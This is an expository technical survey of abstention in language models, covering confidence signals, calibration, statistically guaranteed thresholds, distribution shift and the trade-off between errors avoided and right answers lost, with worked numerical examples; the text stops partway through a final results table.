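A system that can decline has two parts. The predictor produces an answer to every question, and the selection rule decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The idea is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. They describe such a system with two numbers, which for simple right-or-wrong answers are:

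- coverage = questions answered / all questions
- selective risk = wrong answers released / questions answered

Selective risk and coverage mean little separately, because a system that declines every question never makes an error. The maths system of Uesato and colleagues had a selective risk of 2.7% at 70% coverage.

The table ranks ten answers by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system releases that answer and all those above it.

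| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.85 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.83 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.81 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.62 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

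Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every trade-off possible with this score. The risk is 30% at full coverage, 14% at 70% and zero at 30%. It doesn't fall steadily as coverage drops, because the confident error at rank 4 counts heavily when the system releases only a few answers. Releasing seven answers gives lower risk and higher coverage than releasing four.

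*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best one possible. A perfect score would rank all seven right answers first, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. In general, if the predictor's accuracy is a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the average risk at 30% at every coverage level.

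The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate even when the predictor stays the same. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tried two scores with the same image classifier. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the probability of the top category as the score, and more than 20% with the variation in the output when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

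### Deriving the threshold from payoffs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and declining earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected score for releasing it is p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

This is the same formula as for an agent's irreversible actions. The threshold is 0.8 when L is 4 and 0.9 when L is 9.

With L = 4, the system in the table releases the first seven answers and scores 6 − 4 = 2 points. Releasing all ten would score 7 − 12 = −5. Stopping after three would have scored 3, but nobody could know that without the answer key. Based on the confidence scores, the next four answers were expected to add 0.85 points.

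Declining often has a drawback too, such as taking up the time of the person who takes over. If declining loses D points, the threshold falls to (L − D) / (1 + L). With L = 4 and D = 1, the threshold is 0.6.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule in general form, in which a system answers when the expected loss from answering is less than the penalty for declining. They also prove that a threshold on expected loss is the best rule for answering as many questions as possible without exceeding a chosen selective risk, and for minimising the risk at a chosen coverage. These two goals are useful when penalties are hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that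 hands control back to the driver.

Most benchmarks set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so the threshold is zero and guessing is always the best policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction would be 9 points.

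Developers can also train a model with such a penalty, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage. With a separate confidence score, an operator can change the trade-off by moving the threshold, without retraining the model.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to each token in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so many systems use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. This signal needs no extra model calls, but the provider has to make the probabilities available. It also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example,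 a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, either with the answer or in a second call. This works with any model, but the numbers are often high and nearly all the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to get a finer score. The output starts with "0.", and the system reads the probability of each of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for a range of scores, and the system averages the midpoints of these ranges, such as 0.95 for the digit 9, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the score is 0.88.

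Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, turned the question into a true-or-false test, known as P(True):

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The system reads the probability of (A) as the next token.

This takes one short extra call. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short-answer tasks when the prompt also showed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", but that requires generating several answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models, which suggests that models have especially great difficulty recognising their own mistakes.

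Agreement between samples is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten match, the score is 0.7. Ten samples require ten full generations, which takes a lot of compute for a model that reasons at length, but a system that already uses majority voting can compute the score from the samples it has. The method also requires checking whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and harder for sentences.

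Semantic entropy deals with this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers.
2. Use a language model to compare them, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over the groups.

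Suppose six of the ten answers name Paris in different words. If the other four all name Lyon, the entropy is 0.67, and if they name four different cities, it is 1.23. Agreement is 60% in both cases, so entropy also measures how scattered the remaining answers are. It is zero when all ten mean the same thing. (Farquhar and colleagues also use a version that takes token probabilities into account, with similar results.)

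The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in how specific they are. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the entropy was misleadingly high. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of new answers to those questions.

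A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. To train a probe, developers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit the classifier to predict which of the model's answers were right. The probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and may work poorly on kinds of questions that weren't in its training data.

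Kadavath and colleagues used a related method to predict success from the question alone, so that a system could decline before writing anything. They trained the whole model along with an extra output for this prediction. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when they gave the model an encyclopedia article containing the answer.

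| Signal | Extra model calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | None, or one short call | None |
| P(True) | One short call | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | Several full answers | Answers that a program can compare |
| Semantic entropy | About ten full answers, plus comparisons | A tool for comparing meanings |
| Probe | None | Activations and labelled examples |

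*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) concludes that no existing signal both takes little compute and gives a trustworthy probability. Its remedy is to train the model to state the score a probe would give, so the probe is no longer needed after training.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If one bin holds the seven most confident answers in the ten-question example and another holds the other three, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.19 and the ECE is 0.08.

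Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the right answer scores higher in 16 of the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.76.

Abstention depends mainly on how the confidence scores rank the answers. If every score in the table were halved, calibration would be poor, but a threshold of 0.4 would release the same seven answers as before. If every answer had a score of 0.7, calibration would be perfect, since seven of the ten are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the system would have no way to choose which answers to withhold.

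Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged if it preserves the order of answers by confidence. In their tests on image classifiers, a standard recalibration method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but hardly improved selective accuracy. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and helped the most. Some recalibration methods can do harm by giving many answers the same score.

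Calibration still matters for the payoff rule, because a threshold of 0.8 is right only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. A developer can use labelled examples to find which raw score corresponds to that chance. The next section explains how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

A threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a combined confidence score on one family of models and applied it to others. In five of six transfers, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, close to the 0.82 to 0.87 of scores fitted on the same family. Calibration transferred much less reliably. For one family, the ECE was 0.34 with a transferred score and 0.10 with its own.

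Lucky guesses also limit how well any score can rank answers to multiple-choice questions. Althoubi calculates this limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share K of the answers:

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

No score can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs count as half. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

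[ K + ½ (1 − K) c ] / a

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, one Gemma 3 model answered 38.6% correctly. By this calculation, it answered only 18% correctly without guessing, more than half of its right answers were guesses, and the highest possible AUROC was about 0.73. Its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.61, which is poor, but less so relative to that limit.

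### How the signals compare

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording, and 0.687 for a trained probe. These averages cover 30 combinations of tasks and models, but the models date from 2023 or earlier.

Signals that require less computation have since done better on short factual questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a signal from the first token of a single answer. The signal's mean AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning across several samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its advantage over sampling is small, but it requires a fraction of the computation.

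Stated confidence can be almost useless in a small model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B, which gave nearly every answer the highest rating. Token entropy reached 0.701, and probes ranged from 0.619 in the first layer to 0.837 in a middle layer. Consistency across ten samples reached 0.999 in the same experiment, but that score seems to count how many samples were correct, which a system in use couldn't calculate without an answer key.

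In one test with a distilled reasoning model, P(True) scored better than average token probability, but both scored worse than giving every answer a confidence of 50% would. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. P(True) scored between 0.36 and 0.37 and average token probability scored 0.43, while a constant 50% would score 0.25.

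The choice of measure can also change which signal looks best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagreed on whether stated confidence was better than token probability, and shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement had the highest correlation with correctness for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence had the lower average risk across the risk-coverage curve (0.30, against 0.44 for agreement). An error near the top of the ranking affects the risk at almost every level of coverage, so a few wrong answers with high agreement could explain the difference. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 questions.

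### Confidence after long reasoning

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that reason at length before answering. They compared stated confidence, agreement and the simple average of the two on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. The AUROC scores were:

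| Signal | Samples | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence was a useful signal even from a single sample, although its AUROC on law questions was only 0.574. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight samples. This is probably because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Using both signals with eight samples instead of two took four times as much compute and added only two to four points.

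Combining signals doesn't always help. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, including agreement, token probability and response length, to eight open models and tested it on four benchmarks not used for fitting. On average it was no better than agreement alone. The six signals did not include stated confidence, and agreement was measured over eight samples per question, which gives a much finer score than two samples.

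Token probability is a poor basis for deciding whether to answer after long reasoning. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. When the 8-billion-parameter model gave its answer token a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly measures how firmly that answer was settled. Entropy over eight sampled answers was much more reliable, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model.

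Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. With the 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Agreement was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when reasoning was on. No measure of agreement can catch an error that appears in every sample. Althoubi cites a test by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for errors that were the same in every sample.

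The wording of the reasoning can also affect confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For the five models trained to reason at length, this probability was overconfident (ECE 0.19 to 0.42) and barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.50 to 0.60).

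Ozaki and colleagues looked for words and phrases in the reasoning that predicted the confidence score. Across several models, "final answer" and meaningless repetitions such as "option option" predicted higher confidence, while "mistake" and "perhaps" predicted lower confidence. Most of these phrases had little connection with whether the answer was right. Many of the same phrases also predicted the confidence that models gave when asked for a number, so asking doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

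It is less clear that the phrases cause the overconfidence. When the researchers told the models to avoid five phrases linked to high confidence, the ECE fell for six of the seven models and stayed the same for the other. They take this as evidence of a causal effect. But the ECE also fell for five of the seven when they told the models to use those phrases, so some of the improvement may come simply from changing the prompt.

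Expressions of doubt in the reasoning can also mislead. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. After adjusting for solution length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, so the count was only a proxy for length. Length takes no extra computation to obtain and worked well on open-ended maths (AUROC 0.76 to 0.97), probably because harder problems need longer solutions. On multiple-choice questions its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, and of all the signals Althoubi tested, length lost the most accuracy when applied to new kinds of questions.

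## Setting the abstention threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that gave a low error rate on past questions can do worse on new ones, even if they are of the same kind. This is partly due to chance, since a system with a true error rate of 5% will sometimes err on only 3% of test questions. Choosing the threshold makes this worse, because a developer who tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest error rate tends to pick one that did well partly by luck.

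A calibration set of labelled examples can deal with both problems. The developer uses it to estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be at a given threshold, and adopts that threshold only if an error rate that high would be acceptable.

### From a calibration set to a threshold

The developer first chooses a target error rate α and an acceptable chance δ that the procedure will pick a threshold that misses the target. Both are often 5%. The procedure is then:

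1. Run the system on every calibration question, record the confidence score and mark the answer right or wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If none passes, the target is out of reach with this model, score and calibration set.

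Suppose a threshold accepts 400 answers and 12 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%. The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate p at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

P(12 or fewer errors in 400 answers, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.8%, so the threshold meets a 5% target. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound by adding √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed rate, where m is the number of accepted answers. Here it adds 6.1 percentage points, which gives a bound of 9.1%, so the same threshold fails.

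With 1,000 calibration questions, the exact bounds might look like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Meets 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | No |
| 0.90 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 0.70 | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | 6.2% | No |
| 0.60 | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 9.8% | No |

A developer who looked only at observed error rates would choose 0.70. The strictest threshold fails even though none of its 50 accepted answers was wrong, because 50 is too few. At this confidence level, it takes 59 accepted answers without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify at most 1%.

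### Correcting for many thresholds

Each bound in the table has a 5% chance of being too low, so testing more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in K independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^K, which is 64% for twenty tests at δ = 0.05. Thresholds tested on the same calibration set share many of their answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

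The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which computes each bound with δ/K instead of δ. With K = 20 thresholds, this raises the bound for 12 errors in 400 from 4.8% to just over 6%, so the threshold no longer passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which needs about ten tests for 1,000 examples. However, the search can miss a suitable threshold, because the error rate among accepted answers doesn't always fall as the threshold gets stricter.

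Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The developer fixes an order for the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order is valid, but a poor one can end the search before it reaches thresholds that would pass. In the example, a search that starts at 0.95 ends immediately, while one that starts at 0.90 reaches 0.80. *Learn then Test* (2021) also allows several starting points and divides δ among them.

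### Three promises that are easy to confuse

The procedure above limits selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. Other methods limit errors over all questions, or promise that a set of answers will contain a right one. These promises can differ greatly in what they mean for a user:

| Promise | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Few errors among answered questions | Wrong answers released / questions answered |
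| Few errors over all questions | Wrong answers released / all questions |
| Sets that contain a right answer | Questions whose set includes a right answer / all questions |

Suppose a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong. It meets a 5% error limit over all questions, but 12.5% of the answers users receive are wrong. If it answered only 100 questions, the same limit would allow half of the answers to be wrong.

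In the conformal literature, "coverage" means the third quantity, the share of questions whose set includes a right answer. This differs from coverage as used so far, which is the share of questions the system answers. A method with 95% conformal coverage may give every user a set containing several wrong answers.

### Limiting errors among answered questions

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the loosest threshold that passes along with every stricter one. This amounts to fixed-sequence testing from the strict end, so in practice the search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers. The paper compares COIN with conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate predictor of correctness and compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, COIN kept 85% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's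 right answers with a 15% error target, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. The target was undemanding, since the model got only about 16.5% of the questions wrong before any abstention.

On this dataset, COIN often seemed to keep more correct answers with the Hoeffding bound than with the exact bound. The scoring probably explains this, because the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one and so can't select a looser threshold. A trial scored zero if its test error rate exceeded the target, which happens less often with a more cautious threshold.

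Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a similar procedure, CIC, on seven models. They used semantic entropy as the score and split the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. For three of the models on CommonsenseQA, the exact bound gave these results:

| Model | Wrong when answering everything | 5% target: answered, wrong among answered | 10% target: answered, wrong among answered |
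|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1%, 4.4% | 86.5%, 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1%, 4.1% | 60.8%, 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1%, 5.5% | 13.2%, 7.1% |

For Vicuna-13B, no threshold met the 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the test error rate averaged 5.5%. The guarantee allows some excess error in these splits because it limits how often calibration produces an unsafe threshold, not what share of the passing thresholds are unsafe. When few calibration sets produce a passing threshold, a large share of those that do can be sets that had unusually few errors by chance.

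Dong and Shinnou also prove the guarantee only for bounds computed with δ/K, but in their experiments they used the full δ and cited fixed-sequence testing as the justification. Fixed-sequence testing requires stopping at the first failure, and their printed algorithm continues past it, so neither the proof nor fixed-sequence testing establishes the guarantee for that algorithm.

Some methods guarantee only that the error rate meets the target on average over possible calibration sets, which lets them accept more answers. One of them, LEC, passes a threshold if (errors + 1) / accepted answers is at most the target α. With 400 accepted answers and a 5% target, LEC allows up to 19 errors, compared with 12 under the exact bound.

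Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that LEC can fail to meet even this weaker guarantee. In a constructed case with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, its error rate is 20.8%. This happens because choosing the loosest threshold that passes favours one whose observed error rate is low by chance.

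Their remedy, SC-LEC, first uses separate data to certify one safe threshold, called the anchor, and then considers only a limited number of looser ones. Obtaining the proof this way means declining many more questions. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% error target, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 77.5% of the questions under the better version of SC-LEC, with an error rate of 7.8%. Under LEC it answered nearly all of them, with an error rate of 16.0%, still within the target. Choosing the anchor to maximise the number of answers removed almost all of this gap. *Learn then Test*, which gives a stronger kind of guarantee, answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons, so it seems the better default.

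### Limiting errors over all questions

A limit on errors over all questions is easier to guarantee, because making the threshold stricter can only remove errors from the total. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this fact. Their method belongs to the conformal family, which uses calibration examples to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution for the data. With n calibration examples, it picks the loosest threshold for which

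(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 examples and a 5% target, the threshold can let through at most 49 errors. The added 1 accounts for the fact that the next question may also produce an error. The method needs no correction for trying many thresholds, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that use confidence bounds to give a high-probability guarantee.

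They ran Gemini Pro on questions about people's schedules, with a target error rate of 10% and a score based on agreement between samples. With 3,200 calibration examples, the system declined to answer about 12% of the questions and answered about 8% incorrectly. A threshold chosen from the observed error rate alone did equally well, so the conformal adjustment hardly matters with that much data. With only ten examples and token probability as the score, the unadjusted threshold exceeded the target, with errors on 11.0% of questions, while the conformal threshold averaged 9.2%.

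One result for the high-probability versions looks wrong. With ten examples, one version gave wrong answers to 12.3% of questions on average. Ten examples are too few to certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence, because the exact bound is 26% even with no errors, so the system should have declined every question.

### Sets that contain a right answer

For multiple-choice questions, the standard conformal procedure gives each calibration question a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. With 999 calibration questions and a 90% coverage target, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the prediction set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first three, and the user still has to choose among them.

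Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, build the list by sampling. Their method has two stages:

1. Find the smallest number of samples for which the upper bound on the share of questions without a right answer is at most α. If even the maximum number of samples isn't enough, the system abstains.
2. Remove uncertain answers, using a threshold that loses every right answer from at most a share β of the sets that had one.

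The overall limit on the share of answer sets with no right answer is 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β), or α + β − αβ. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed within it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, where 13.2% of its sets had no right answer. In an example with β at 10%, the second stage reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

SAFER's first stage improves on TRON, an earlier method that ignored calibration questions for which no sample was right. SAFER counts those questions as failures, so it stayed within its targets. With one model, TRON missed the right answer on more than 6% of TriviaQA questions when the target was 3%.

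Another weakness is that a fixed risk level treats clear and ambiguous questions alike. *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks the risk level for each question and returns a single answer, a set of answers or an abstention. CAP kept its 90% coverage target and improved one measure of selective answering by up to 21.2% over fixed conformal methods. Its guarantee concerns how closely the coverage measured in tests matches the policy's expected coverage, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for any particular question.

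### A guarantee for a single question

Chance-constrained inference needs no calibration set and makes a promise about one question at a time. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, treats each sampled answer as a random draw that may be invalid. The system works as follows:

1. Sample an answer and have an automatic verifier check it.
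2. Update the share of invalid answers so far, with a margin of error above and below it.
3. If the upper limit is within the risk budget, return the next sampled answer.
4. If the lower limit exceeds the budget, abstain. Otherwise take another sample, and abstain if the maximum is reached.

The margin after n samples is √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n ). It is wider than an ordinary Hoeffding margin because it must hold no matter how many samples the system draws before stopping.

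Mohandas tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 40% risk budget and at most 40 samples. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. It took an average of 9.3 samples for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones. These averages are too low for the formula, which requires at least 17 samples to bring the upper limit down to 40%, even if all are valid, and at least seven to rule a question out, even if all are invalid. The experiments must therefore have used a narrower margin than the one in the proof.

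A 40% budget is also far too loose for most uses. With a 5% budget, the formula requires more than 1,200 valid samples in a row for each question. A verifier good enough to judge those samples could instead check the answer the system is about to return.

### What the labels have to get right

A statistical guarantee depends on accurate labels in the calibration set. Programs usually label open-ended answers by comparing them with a reference answer, which can mislabel them. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, so their bound limits answers that score below 0.6 rather than answers that are false.

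Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked several comparison methods by hand on 100 of the schedule questions. A common measure of word overlap mislabelled 45 answers, and a version that ignored extra words in the answer mislabelled 13. A prompted language model with a calibrated cutoff mislabelled 4. They calculate that the true error rate could then be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate, so a 5% limit could allow a true error rate of 10%.

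Before calibration, the developer also has to settle the rule for judging answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires the same rule during evaluation, since a different one would change the error rate that the threshold is supposed to control.

### When the questions change

Calibration methods assume that calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A change in the mix of questions breaks this assumption. Suppose a system's released answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 12% of the time on hard ones. If 90% of its released answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 3%. If only half are, the rate is 7%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

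The same example shows why an average guarantee may not protect a particular user. Someone who asks only hard questions gets wrong answers 12% of the time, even though the system as a whole meets a 5% limit.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials when the mix of questions shifted towards harder ones. Separate thresholds for each group of questions stayed at or near the limit.

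Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data and leaves more questions unanswered. If the 400 accepted answers in the earlier example fall into four groups of 100 with three errors each, the bound is 7.6% for each group, compared with 4.8% for all 400 together. In the same paper's tests, using separate thresholds for each subject and difficulty level reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8%. Leaving out the correction for testing many groups raised that share to 58.4%. This caused no violations in that test, but the guarantee is no longer proven without the correction.

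Groups help only if the developer can anticipate how the questions will change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests abstention rules with two underlying models in nine environments that differ from the calibration data, with three runs in each. The target was 10% errors among answered questions, with a 10% chance of failure, so about three of the 27 tests could be expected to miss it even with a valid guarantee. These were the results for two of the rules:

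| Rule and model | Answered | Wrong among answered | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, first model | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, second model | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV monitor, first model | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV monitor, second model | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The conformal sets did badly partly because they control whether a set contains the right answer, not the error rate among answered questions. The monitor kept the average error rate well below the target, but it exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee allows. On the first model, an ordinary uncertainty threshold did almost as well, answering 37.9% of the questions with 6.4% errors and exceeding the limit in five tests. A developer who expects the questions to change therefore needs to keep labelling a sample of recent ones and recalibrate when the error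 rate rises.

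## What abstention costs and where it fails

A threshold that meets its error target can still withhold many correct answers, because the guarantee limits errors among released answers but not how often the system declines to answer.

### Right answers lost for each wrong one avoided

One measure of the downside of abstention is the ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers avoided. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, abstaining is worthwhile when this ratio is below L.

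Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, provide figures for this calculation. Their method, reinforced hesitation, trains a model with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a deduction of L points for a wrong answer. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different penalties and tested them on the harder problems in MATH. Some of the figures here follow from the others:

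| Penalty L in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.2 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 3.0 |

As a model abstains more, it gives up more right answers for each further error it avoids. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 10 loses about seven right answers per additional error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

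Declining also loses fewer correct answers when the model would mostly have been wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to decline 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. On PopQA, 40.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 22.3% before the training. On GPQA the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. If the original model answered nearly everything, the new one avoided more than ten wrong answers for each right one lost on PopQA, and about four on GPQA.

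Among current models, the willingness to decline varies enormously. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. The shares of right and wrong answers below are estimates from their published rates:

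| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined when no option was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
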